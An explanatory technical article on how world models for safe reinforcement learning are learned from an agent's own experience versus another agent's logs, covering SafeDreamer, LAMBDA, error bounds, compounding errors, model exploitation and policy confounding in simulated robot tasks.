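# Learning world models for safe action: the agent's own experience versus another agent's logs

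## World models, safety limits and the two sources of data

A world model is a learned predictor of what will happen if an agent takes a given action. An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a program that recommends drug doses. World models belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour using a numerical reward as feedback. They are useful for safety because an agent that can predict a collision may avoid it without first having to learn from a crash.

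The model has to learn from records of actions and their outcomes. These records come either from the agent's own experience or from the logs of another agent, such as a human driver, a clinician or an earlier robot controller. Each source leaves different gaps in what the model learns.

### One robot and its limit

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. One of the robots, the Car, has two independently driven wheels side by side and a third that rolls freely at the back. At every time step the controller chooses an *action*, aₜ, which is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1 that set the forces on the left and right wheels.

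The *state*, sₜ, is everything that affects what happens next: the Car's position, speed and heading, and the obstacles' positions. The Car has no direct access to the state. It receives an *observation*, xₜ, which contains 24 numbers from sensors on its body (acceleration, velocity, rotation and so on) and a set of simulated lidar readings. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists 16 lidar readings for the goal alone.

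The Car's task is to drive to a goal. Each time it arrives, the simulator moves the goal, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The *reward*, rₜ, has two parts, one for getting closer to the goal and one for reaching it. Eight hazards lie at random places on the floor, according to *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same task. Driving into a hazard produces a *safety cost*, cₜ, which the simulator reports separately and does not subtract from the reward. An older version of the benchmark reported cost only as 0 or 1. Ji and colleagues object that this loses information, since a vase that the robot nudges counts the same as one it hits at speed.

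A *policy*, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Safe reinforcement learning looks for the policy that solves a constrained problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many runs of the policy, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit on cost. This setting is called a constrained Markov decision process, and it allows several limits at once, one for each kind of harm. Because cost is separate from reward, the designer does not have to decide in advance how many goals would make up for one trip through a hazard.

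The limit applies to the average cost per episode, though. Ignoring discounting, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 240 in the tenth averages 24, which satisfies a limit of 25.

Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 and ran nine algorithms on the Car's task, none of which uses a world model. PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, earned a reward of 32.57 with a cost of 58.91. PPO-Lag, which adds a penalty that grows while cost exceeds the limit, reduced the cost to 9.84, but its reward fell to 14.57. Four of the eight algorithms designed to respect the limit did so, but even in this toy task the best of those four earned only 18.49, a little over half of PPO's reward.

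### What the model predicts

Formally, a world model is a probability distribution over the next state, the reward and the cost, given the current state and an action:

p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ, cₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also includes the next observation and a signal for whether the episode ends among a world model's outputs. A policy maps a situation to an action, whereas a world model maps a situation and an action to the consequences. It therefore returns a prediction for any action, including ones that nobody has tried in that situation.

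The Car receives only observations, so the model has to build its internal state from their history. A hazard still exists after it leaves sensor range, and the internal state has to keep track of it. Wang and colleagues warn that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a detail that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

One common design is the recurrent state-space model of the Dreamer family. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3. The model's internal state consists of a memory hₜ and a compact code zₜ made of discrete categories.

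1. The recurrent memory updates itself from the previous memory, code and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. The encoder combines this memory with the new observation and draws a code: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
3. The next-state predictor guesses the same code from memory alone, without the observation: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ).
4. Several output heads, which are small networks attached to the pair (hₜ, zₜ), predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues and reconstruct the observation.

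DreamerV3 has no output head that predicts cost. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds one and trains it on recorded costs, in the same way as the reward head.

Training pulls the predictor's guess towards the encoder's code. It also pulls the code towards the guess, at a tenth of the weight, so that codes become easier to predict. On its own, this second pull would encourage useless codes that carry no information, because such codes are perfectly predictable. Training guards against this in two ways. The heads must reconstruct the observation from the code, which forces information into it, and both pulls switch off once the guess and the code are close enough (a divergence below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits). Reconstruction also matters for safety. When Huang and colleagues varied the reconstruction loss and the size of the internal state, both had a large effect on how far their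 agent could reduce cost.

Step 3 makes the model useful for looking ahead. After training, the model can run without observations by repeatedly feeding its latest guessed code back into the memory together with a candidate action. The result is an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of future states that comes from the model instead of the environment. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images and a list of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames.

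The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists designs that keep this scheme but replace the recurrent network with a transformer or a structured state-space sequence model (S4). DreamerV3 remains the reference point, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes it as representative of the field.

### Three ways to use the model for safety

One version of SafeDreamer makes a new plan at every time step. It samples many action sequences, some at random and some from a policy trained only for reward, and runs each through the world model. It adds up each sequence's predicted cost over the short planning horizon and scales the sum to the length of a full episode so that it can be compared with the limit. If too few sequences fall under the limit, it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first. Otherwise it discards the unsafe ones and ranks the rest by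 predicted reward. It then samples new sequences around the best ones, repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds, and carries out only the first action of the final plan.

**Training a policy on imagined rollouts.** Planning at every step is slow. The alternative is to practise inside the model beforehand. Starting from a stored observation, the policy picks actions and the model predicts the consequences, for 15 steps in SafeDreamer and 16 in DreamerV3. Separate networks, the critics, estimate the reward and cost that would follow after the rollout stops. The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher value of

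reward − λ × (cost − d)

where λ is a multiplier that rises while predicted cost exceeds the limit and falls back towards zero when it does not. (SafeDreamer adds a further penalty term that steadies the updates.) In use the policy acts at once, with no planning. Wang and colleagues add a caution: such a policy may never query the model again, yet it keeps whatever biases it picked up in imagination.

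Neither planning nor the trained policy did better on every task. With moving obstacles, Huang and colleagues got more reward from planning, perhaps because the planner could respond to changes as they happened. In another task, the quickest way for the robot to push a box was to wedge its head into a gap in it. The trained policy learned to do this, but the planner struggled to, probably because it searched too few action sequences and they were too short. Across five camera-only tasks, the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also uses a world model, with 94.3% lower safety cost. All of these results come from simulation, with a separate model for each task.

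**Checking proposed actions.** A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. Suppose the Car's policy proposes full force on both wheels. The filter uses the world model to predict the result and, if the prediction includes a hazard, substitutes another action, such as braking. Wang and colleagues note that such a filter can prevent visible harm while the fault in the policy or model behind it goes undiagnosed. A filter that relies on the same world model as the policy will also tend to miss the hazards the policy misses.

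### Own experience and logs

All three uses depend on the data the model learned from. *Own experience*, or online data, is what the agent gathers by acting in the environment while it learns. *Logs*, or offline data, are a fixed record of how another agent behaved. A dataset's *collecting policy* is the rule that produced its actions, whether a program or a person followed it.

| | Own experience | Another agent's logs |
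|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the actions | The learning agent's current policy | The collecting policy, for example a driver or an older controller |
| Whether the data can grow | Yes, wherever the current policy goes | No |
| Who bears the risk of collecting them | The learning agent and anyone near it, often while its policy is still poor | The agent that left the logs and the people around it, before learning began |
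| What the learner knows about the reason for each action | All of it: its own policy computed the action from inputs it has on record | Only what the log contains, which may omit what the other agent was reacting to |

The third row explains much of the interest in logs. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists cost, safety and hardware as reasons why learning by trial and error is often impractical outside simulation. A hospital cannot let a program try out doses on patients, but it has years of records. The last row shows where those records are weakest. If a doctor gave a drug because a patient looked frail, and nobody recorded the frailty, the data will make the drug look worse than it is. Statisticians call this problem confounding.

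The replay buffer of a Dreamer-type agent falls between the two sources of data. It stores the agent's past observations and actions, and the agent trains on samples from it. This data counts as the agent's own experience only while its current policy can still add to it. After that, the agent is in much the same position as one learning from another agent's logs, except that it knows how its earlier policy chose actions.

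An experiment by Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that this distinction matters. They trained agents on Atari games, then froze the replay buffer and continued training from the same network weights. Performance collapsed, even though the only change was that no new data came in. These agents had no world model, so the result may not apply to agents that have one, but it does show that having produced the data once is not enough to prevent such a collapse.

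### Coverage and the two kinds of uncertainty

*Coverage* is how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a new policy will reach. It depends on the policy as much as on the data. A thousand hours of the Car driving forwards around hazards may cover a cautious forward-driving policy well but barely cover one that reverses between them. In a small maze, researchers can measure coverage by counting. Chen and colleagues counted how often each cell along an agent's path appeared in the stored data. With camera images or dozens of sensor readings, almost no state recurs exactly, so researchers must rely on indirect signs.

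Poor coverage leads to *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets in use. A state unlike anything in the data is an *out-of-distribution state*. Most of machine learning has to deal with some shift, but Ostrovski and colleagues stress that control is unusual because the learned policy itself determines which situations come up, so changing the policy also changes the situations it has to handle.

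A model may fail to predict what happens next for two reasons. The outcome may be inherently random (*aleatoric uncertainty*), as when a wheel slips on a wet floor about half the time, and more data will not change that. Or the model may have been trained on too little data (*epistemic uncertainty*), in which case more would help. Chen and colleagues use the model's prediction error as a rough sign that a state is new, but the error reflects both kinds of uncertainty and can only be measured after the Car has moved.

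An *ensemble* estimates epistemic uncertainty beforehand. It consists of several models trained on the same task, each from a different random starting point and often on a different resample of the data. Plentiful data force the models to agree, but their predictions tend to diverge where data are thin, because little constrains them there. The spread of their predictions, called *ensemble disagreement*, is the uncertainty estimate.

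Suppose five models each predict the probability that a move will take the Car into a hazard:

- On the wet floor, which the data cover well, all five predict 0.5.
- For a reverse turn that the data barely contain, they predict 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95.

The average prediction is 0.5 for both moves, so a planner that used only the average would treat them alike. The two moves differ in the source of their variance. If p is one model's prediction, the total variance of the outcome is the average of p(1 − p), which is the randomness the models predict, plus the variance of p across models, which is their disagreement. The total is 0.25 for both moves. On the wet floor, all of it is randomness. For the reverse turn, 0.105 is randomness and 0.145 is disagreement, so more than half of the uncertainty is the kind that data could reduce.

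Five models with the same architecture and the same gap in their data may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their disagreement is small where it should be large. Wang and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates can deteriorate under distribution shift, which is when an agent needs them most. Although high disagreement is a good reason for caution, low disagreement is much weaker evidence that a move is safe.

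## How a prediction error becomes an unsafe action

A world model's mistakes matter for safety only when they change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues describe the route from mistake to harm as a chain in which each change causes the next:

internal state → predicted future → estimated cost → ranking of plans → action → harm → new data

Suppose the Car detected a hazard a moment ago and a box now hides it. Its planner is comparing two plans, and it rejects any plan with a predicted cost above 5. Driving straight on would put the Car in the hazard for 12 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. A detour would avoid the hazard but earn less reward. The chain could run like this:

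1. The internal state is wrong. The model's memory has lost the hazard's position, so it represents an empty floor.
2. The predicted future is wrong. The next-state predictor may have no fault of its own, but it starts from an empty floor and so predicts an empty floor.
3. The estimated cost is wrong. The model predicts a cost of 0 for driving straight on, when the true cost is 12.
4. The ranking changes. Both plans now fall under the limit, so the planner compares them by reward and puts driving straight on first.
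5. The action is unsafe. The Car accelerates, and by the time its sensors pick up the hazard again it may be too close to stop.

If a prediction error causes an accident while the agent is still learning, the accident enters its training data and may correct the model, whereas a model trained only on logs doesn't get that correction.

Errors can also enter later in the chain. If the designer never defined a cost for that kind of hazard, the model may predict every movement correctly and the planner will still produce a path through it. If the wheels respond late, even a sound plan can lead into the hazard. Wang and colleagues attribute each failure to the earliest link that went wrong, because different failures need different fixes. Improving the memory, for example, will not supply a missing cost. An accident alone does not show which link failed, and they note that studies of real systems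 often lack the intermediate records needed to identify it.

### Errors that change a decision

Many wrong predictions don't change which plan the agent chooses. Wang and colleagues call an error *decision-critical* if it changes at least one safety-relevant part of the decision. It might change which plans count as acceptable, which of them rank as safest, how much more risk the agent estimates it can take, which action it selects, or how close to danger it predicts it will come.

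A small error can be decision-critical even when a larger one is not. The planner in the earlier example has a cost limit of 5. If the model predicts a cost of 6 for a plan whose true cost is 12, it is off by 6, but the planner still rejects the plan. If the model predicts 4 for a plan whose true cost is 6, it is off by only 2, but the planner accepts a plan it should have rejected.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a test that compares two models, M and M′. An evaluator gives both models the same internal state and the same set of plans, then lists the safety-relevant results each produces, G(M) and G(M′). The test returns 1 if the lists differ and 0 if they match. Its output depends on the planner, the constraints and the plans under consideration, so an error that makes no difference with the current plans may become critical when the planner considers a new one. The test also needs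 a trustworthy reference model. If both models no longer represent the hazard behind the box, their results match and the test returns 0.

### How far a model can misjudge a policy's cost

For a policy fixed in advance, the error in a model's estimate of the total cost is bounded. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves this for reward, and the same steps work for cost.

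Suppose that only the model's next-state probabilities are wrong, and that its cost for every state and action is correct and lies between 0 and C. The *L1 error* of a prediction is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and true probabilities of all possible next states. If the Car will enter a hazard with probability 0.105 and the model predicts 0.100, the gap is 0.005 for entering it and 0.005 for missing it, so the L1 error is 0.01. Half of the L1 error, here 0.005, is the amount of probability the model assigned to the wrong next states.

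1. The highest possible total cost is C + γC + γ²C + …, which equals C/(1 − γ). No future can be worse than that, and none can cost less than 0.
2. A prediction with L1 error e puts e/2 of the probability in the wrong place. At worst, it swaps the most costly future for a free one. The expected future cost is then wrong by at most (e/2) × C/(1 − γ).
3. Now compare the true and predicted totals from some state. The immediate cost is the same in both and cancels out. What remains is γ times the mistake made at this step, plus γ times the difference between the two totals at the next real state. Applying the same comparison to that next state, and the one after it, turns the whole difference into a sum of one-step mistakes with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on.
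4. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the largest average mistake from step 2 gives the bound:

|true total cost − predicted total cost| ≤ γC / (2(1 − γ)²) × ε

Here ε is the average L1 error in the states that the policy really visits, with earlier steps weighing more.

With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the model's predicted total cost can be off by up to 49.5 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99, but only by up to 0.45 out of 10 at γ = 0.9. The agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead at γ = 0.99 and roughly 10 at γ = 0.9. A longer horizon increases the possible error in two ways, by leaving room for more mistakes and by letting each mistake affect more of the future. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in the predicted reward are less serious, and the same holds for cost. If the cost head were off by 0.01 at every step and the rest of the model were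 perfect, the total would be off by at most 1 out of 100 at γ = 0.99.

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability moves between the best and worst futures and every mistake is in the same direction. In practice, a model often confuses neighbouring positions that lead to similar futures, and some mistakes cancel out.

Still, a single bad prediction can reach the bound. Suppose the Car's first move has an even chance of trapping it permanently in a hazard, but the model predicts no chance of this and all its later predictions are exact. The first prediction has an L1 error of 1, but at γ = 0.99 the first step carries only 1% of the weight, so the average error is 0.01. The predicted cost is 0, while the true cost is 49.5.

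Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, rule this case out by requiring the L1 error to be at most ε in *every* state. Under that condition, the usual bound overstates the possible error in predicted cost, because it counts probability the model has already misplaced as if it could be misplaced again. For ε = 0.01, their corrected bound is 33.1 out of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 0.43 out of 10 at γ = 0.9. They prove that no tighter bound is possible under the same condition, using an example that is easy to adapt to the Car. If the Car is stuck in a hazard forever, but the model gives it a 0.5% chance of escaping at each step, the true cost at γ = 0.99 is 100 and the predicted cost is 66.9.

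Developers can rarely check either condition directly, because their data contain outcomes and not the true probabilities. They usually train the model to minimise a different measure of error, the KL divergence. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) bounds the average L1 error by the square root of twice the average KL divergence. An average KL divergence of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the average L1 error is below about 0.14. At γ = 0.99, the first bound would then be 700 when the maximum possible is 100, so it would guarantee nothing. For a new policy learned from the model, Ross and Bagnell's bound includes an extra factor for coverage.

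### How errors compound over a rollout

In an imagined rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so a mistake at one step can affect all the later ones. Lobel and Parr's proof limits how fast the model and the environment can diverge. If the model's L1 error is at most 0.01 in every state, their probability distributions over states keep at least 99.5% of their overlap at each step. The guaranteed overlap is about 93% after 15 steps, the length of SafeDreamer's rollouts. It falls to 61% after 100 steps and to below 1% after 1,000, the length of one of the Car's episodes.

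When a model predicts positions and speeds, how fast its error grows also depends on whether the environment shrinks or stretches small differences. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) analyses this for models that predict a single next state instead of a probability distribution. Each step adds new error and also changes the existing gap between the imagined and real states. The policy can widen this gap further, because it reacts to the imagined state and so chooses a different action than it would in the real one.

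If each step adds 1 cm of error but also shrinks the existing gap by a fifth, the imagined Car is about 5 cm from the real one after 15 steps. With the same error per step, the distance is 15 cm if the existing gap neither shrinks nor grows, and 72 cm if each step stretches it by a fifth. The bound in *On Training in Imagination* holds only if the stretching factor multiplied by γ is below 1, so at γ = 0.99 it does not cover the last case, where the factor is 1.2. This is a problem for safety because a vehicle that is about to skid or tip over is probably an example of that case.

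Short rollouts leave less time for errors to build up, but they miss later hazards. A 15-step rollout ends before a hazard that the Car would reach at step 20. For that hazard, the agent has to rely on its cost critic, which is also a learned estimate.

Replanning at every step also helps, because each rollout starts from a new observation instead of an old prediction. However, Wang and colleagues distinguish errors that accumulate inside the model from errors that grow through action. If a bad prediction has already sent the Car onto a wet floor, the next plan has to start there.

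### Choosing the best-looking plan

So far, we have considered prediction errors for a fixed plan, but a planner searches for plans with a low predicted cost. A plan may score well because it is safe or because the model is badly wrong about it, and the score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

Imagine a planner that has to choose among 100 plans:

| | 50 well-covered plans | 50 poorly covered plans |
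|---|---|---|
| True risk of an accident | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Typical error in the estimate (standard deviation) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Average of the lowest estimate among the 50 | 0.028 | 0.015 |

The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so the model is not biased towards either group. But the planner selects the lowest estimate, and among 50 plans the largest underestimate is on average about 2.25 standard deviations. That is about 0.022 for the well-covered plans and 0.135 for the poorly covered ones, which is more than enough to make the poorly covered plans look safer.

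In this example, the planner picks a poorly covered plan about 65% of the time, and such plans are three times as dangerous as well-covered ones. The plan it picks has an average estimated risk below 0.015 but an average true risk of about 0.115. Picking a plan at random would give an average risk of 0.10, so searching for the safest plan increases the risk.

A more thorough search would make the planner more likely to choose a poorly covered plan. With 500 well-covered and 500 poorly covered plans, it would choose a poorly covered one more than 99% of the time. If the model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.01 for both groups, the planner would almost never choose a poorly covered plan.

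*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner or policy favours actions because the model is wrong about them. It can happen even when the model is unbiased and the agent has no intention to cheat. Overestimating danger does less harm than underestimating it, because the planner drops plans that look too dangerous but carries out plans that look safer than they are. A policy trained on imagined rollouts has the same problem, since training reinforces whatever scores well in the model. Ross and Bagnell describe how this draws a policy towards states that the data rarely cover, if the model underestimates their cost. Many methods therefore add a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost.

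### An early case from a video game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports a clear example of model exploitation. The agent played a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the average score across 100 games is above 750.

A world model learned from recordings of 10,000 games in which the player acted at random. It predicted a compact code for the next frame and whether the player would die. A small controller was then trained entirely inside the model and tested in the real game. A temperature setting controlled how random the model's predictions were.

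| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. With so little randomness, the model's monsters never started shooting, so the agent had nothing to avoid. In other early runs, the agent found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the agent could find such tricks efficiently because its controller had access to the model's internal memory, a bit like a player who can see inside the game's software.

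More randomness made the tricks harder to find. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent solved the real game, although its scores varied widely between games. The model still often got the number of monsters wrong, but this obvious error did not stop the agent from learning to avoid fireballs. The missing fireballs, by contrast, had made its training useless.

The two agents with the highest scores inside the model both failed in the real game, so the failures could not be predicted from those scores. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing each agent in the real game. This method is fine for Doom, but not for a task where a failed test could injure someone.

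Newer models can fail in the same way. Dann and colleagues used a standard method to gather a million steps of data in each of four control tasks and fitted a model to the data. They then trained a new policy using only the model. It failed in three of the four tasks, and succeeded only at balancing a pole on a cart. When they instead gathered data where the model's errors were largest and trained the model to correct them, the new policies came close to the best possible performance in all four. (The "real" environment in these tests was itself a physics simulator, so the gap between model and reality may be larger for a physical robot.)

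### Why low average error does not establish safety

Developers often judge a model by its average prediction error on data they kept out of training. That average can hide a rare but disastrous mistake, such as the Car's first move in the example above. A developer who picks the model with the lowest average error may also pick one that is less accurate in the regions where errors matter most for control. In another of Dann and colleagues' experiments, on a simulated pendulum, standard training produced a lower average error than their method (0.055 versus 0.076) but a higher error in those regions (0.178 versus 0.081).

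Wang and colleagues also cite research in which better next-step prediction did not reliably lead to better control. One reason is that a planner has to compare actions, and a model that predicts what usually happens next very well can still be wrong about which of two actions is safer, especially if the data rarely include one of them. Similarly, even if a model's 90% predictions come true 90% of the time on average, they may come true less often for the plans a planner selects, because it tends to select plans whose predictions are too optimistic.

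A model can lose a hazard before it predicts anything, because its compact internal state has to leave out some details. A distant hazard might cover 8 pixels of a 64-by-64-pixel image, or 0.2% of the picture. The model could drop it and still reconstruct the image almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues describe visual models that used their limited capacity on predictable backgrounds that had nothing to do with the task.

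Leaving out irrelevant detail is often desirable, but judging relevance by reward alone is dangerous. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background, which a model can safely ignore because it has no effect on reward. The Car's hazards do not reduce its reward either, so a model trained only to predict reward could discard them too. Training the model to predict cost as well, as SafeDreamer does, should help to keep hazards in the internal state, but only the kinds that caused a cost in the training data.

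Ensemble disagreement may not reveal the missing hazard either. If all the models in the ensemble use the same compressed state, and that state omits the hazard, their input is the same as for an empty floor. The data contain many empty floors, so the models will all predict that the floor is safe to drive on.

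## Learning the model from the agent's own experience

An agent that learns from its own experience gets its next training data from its current decisions, including the bad ones. This lets it correct many of its prediction errors, but often only after it has acted on them.

### The online cycle

Huang and colleagues train SafeDreamer in a loop that is typical of the field:

1. A random policy drives the robot for a while, and the replay buffer stores every observation, action, reward and cost.
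2. The agent draws 64 sequences of 16 steps from the buffer and refits the world model to them.
3. Starting from the states in those sequences, the model generates 15-step imagined rollouts, which the agent uses to improve its critics and its policy.
4. The improved policy (or the planner) controls the robot for a whole episode, and the buffer stores the new steps.
5. The agent returns to step 2 and repeats the cycle until its performance stops improving.

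The agent does most of its practice inside the model. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier method LAMBDA, which makes 100 updates between episodes. Each update starts from 1,600 stored states and runs 15 steps from each in five versions of the model. That comes to 12 million imagined steps for every 1,000 steps in the environment. A million steps with the Car would take about an hour of driving, but the computation took about 18 hours.

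### Errors that correct themselves and errors that last

Suppose the model predicts that the Car can fit between two hazards, but the gap is too narrow. The planner chooses this route because it is short, and the Car drives into a hazard. That cost is added to the buffer, and the next refit raises the predicted cost of the gap. Model exploitation therefore tends to correct itself while the agent keeps learning, because a planner that favours plans with underestimated costs also collects data about them. The performance of Ostrovski and colleagues' agents collapsed once new data stopped coming in, which is consistent with this, although those agents had no world model.

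The agent may never test an overestimate of danger, because the planner avoids the places where the agent could discover the error. Suppose the Car can use either of two passages. The left one always costs 4. The right one costs 10 on one crossing in five and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is 2 and it is the better choice. The agent tries the right passage once, then always takes the passage with the lower average cost so far.

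If the Car hits the hazard on its first crossing, its estimate for the right passage is 10. If it hits the hazard on the second crossing instead, the estimate is 5. Both are above 4, so it switches to the left passage and never comes back. The chance of this is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

Now suppose the right passage gives a penalty of 10 on four crossings in five. The agent has a 20% chance of avoiding the penalty on its first crossing, which makes the passage look harmless. It then goes back, and the next crossing has an 80% chance of raising its penalty estimate to 5 and ending the mistake. The agent corrects its false confidence quickly, though it has to go through the hazard to do so, whereas it may never correct a false alarm.

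Real agents are less rigid than this. A learned model generalises, so data from similar passages may lower the estimate, and most policies include some randomness that occasionally leads to another try. A strict safety limit makes another try less likely, because it rules out the suspect plan whatever its predicted reward.

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) gave a planner a fixed cost limit. Early in training the policy was unsafe, so the cost critic predicted high costs, the planner rejected most plans and the agent explored very little. The agent's reward began to rise only once the cost estimates fell below the limit. They tried limits from 1 to 25 and found that low limits stalled learning, while higher ones sharply increased violations.

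They also tried removing the critic and adding up only the predicted costs of the next three steps. The agent then learned faster, because its early cost predictions were too low, but it risked detecting hazards too late. Even a limit of 1 for every three steps would allow a cost of nearly 70 over 200 steps.

Huang and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. Their cost model predicts a tiny cost even in completely safe states, so a planner with a limit of zero could reject every plan. They set the limit at 2 instead.

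### What the agent stops seeing

As the policy becomes safer, its new data contain fewer accidents. Many replay buffers discard the oldest steps first. If the buffer holds 200,000 steps and the Car avoids hazards for 200 episodes of 1,000 steps, the buffer no longer contains any steps in which the Car enters a hazard. The networks keep changing as training continues, so they can lose what they learned about hazards.

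Safe steps come to heavily outnumber unsafe ones in the buffer even before the last accident is removed. To compensate, As and colleagues gave unsafe steps more weight when they trained LAMBDA's cost predictor, and Huang and colleagues found signs that a higher weight also helped SafeDreamer reduce cost. Reweighting only works while the buffer still contains some unsafe steps, so data from early accidents are worth keeping.

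The agent's habits also narrow the data it collects. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent's own behaviour can create misleading correlations, because its policy determines which situations occur together. The paper calls this *policy confounding*. It can occur even though the agent's own experience should, in principle, be free of the confounding that affects logs.

In the paper's main example, an agent starts at one end of a maze, where it sees either a green or a purple signal. It has to travel to the other end and pick the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong goal, and −0.1 for every time step. The agent never sees the signal again, but it can remember it.

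After some training, the agent goes up when the signal is green and down when it is purple, then follows the shortest path. Its location then shows which colour the signal was, so the agent can earn the full reward even if its network stops using the signal. Suau and colleagues then tested the agent in a maze with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice made the agent slide from one path to the other, and the agent could no longer choose the correct goal.

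They define the problem by comparing what the agent observes with what would happen under an intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent's network still uses. The policy π confounds it if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same holds for the next state instead of the reward. The left side is the expected reward when the agent reaches Φ(s) by following its policy. On the right, "do" means that someone puts the agent there regardless of how it would normally arrive. In the maze, an agent that follows its policy to the green goal always earns +1, but an agent that someone places there earns +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

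The agents in these experiments had no world model, but a world model could plausibly have the same problem, because the definition concerns predictions of rewards and next states, which are what a world model learns. Suppose the Car has learned to slow down near hazards. In all its recent data, a Car close to a hazard stops in time. A model trained mainly on those data could learn that being close to a hazard is safe and ignore speed, which would be a dangerous mistake if something pushed the Car towards a hazard at full speed.

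Suau and colleagues compared PPO, which learns only from data that its latest policy collected, with DQN, which learns from a replay buffer that mixes data from many past policies. PPO's performance in the altered mazes first rose and then fell as it settled on one path. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 steps kept performing optimally long after it had settled on a path, but with a buffer of 10,000 steps it got worse.

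Random actions also helped. DQN could cope with the small buffer if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random, and PPO did not deteriorate in the icy maze if random actions replaced 20% of its own. Random actions were not always enough in another task, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. Suau and colleagues point out that safety-critical tasks restrict this kind of exploration. A safety limit should prevent random actions next to a hazard, so a large and varied buffer is the less risky remedy.

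These were small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much policy confounding matters in realistic tasks. *Breaking Habits* (2025), which builds on their work, lists five other studies with evidence of policy confounding. In some earlier cases, agents relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to tell how far they had got in a task.

### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

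A method can cause many accidents during training and still produce a safe policy, so it matters whether a result describes training or the final policy. The experiments on LAMBDA and SafeDreamer measure both. The *final cost* is the average cost per episode over ten test episodes, in which the agent no longer learns. The *training cost* is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. The figures below give the training cost per 1,000 steps, the length of one episode, to make it comparable with the final cost.

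Final cost and training cost can differ a lot. Across six simulated tasks, LAMBDA's final cost averaged 16.3 and was under the limit of 25 in every task, but its training cost averaged 36. On the Car's task, the final cost was 23.1 and the training cost was also 36, so the agent exceeded the limit on average during training.

SafeDreamer's final cost was 94.3% lower than LAMBDA's. For that comparison, Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's cost limit from 25 to 2 to match SafeDreamer's.

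### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

LAMBDA takes a Bayesian approach, using a range of models that fit the data instead of a single best one. It tracks how the network's weights change during training, fits a normal distribution to them and draws five sets of weights from that distribution. This requires less memory and computation than training a separate ensemble.

All five models then predict what the current policy would do from the same starting state. LAMBDA uses the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates, even if they come from different models. In symbols, it looks for the policy that solves

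maximise over π: max J(π, p) subject to max J_c(π, p) ≤ d

where J and J_c are the expected total reward and cost if the environment behaved like model p, and each max is over the plausible models.

Suppose the five models predict rewards of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 and costs of 18, 19, 20, 22 and 31. LAMBDA assumes the policy's reward is 15 and its cost is 31. The average cost estimate of 22 would satisfy a limit of 25, but LAMBDA counts the policy as 6 over the limit. Optimism about reward encourages the agent to try things that might work well, but pessimism about cost discourages it when any of the models predicts harm.

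The multiplier λ again sets how heavily the excess cost counts against the policy. After each update,

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(J_c − d))

where μ never decreases during training. In the example, λ would rise by 6μ.

This rule does not guarantee safety, because it depends on the real environment being among the plausible models, and in practice it checks only five of them. Learning also starts with a random policy unless a dataset is already available. How to satisfy the limit throughout learning remains an open question, according to As and colleagues.

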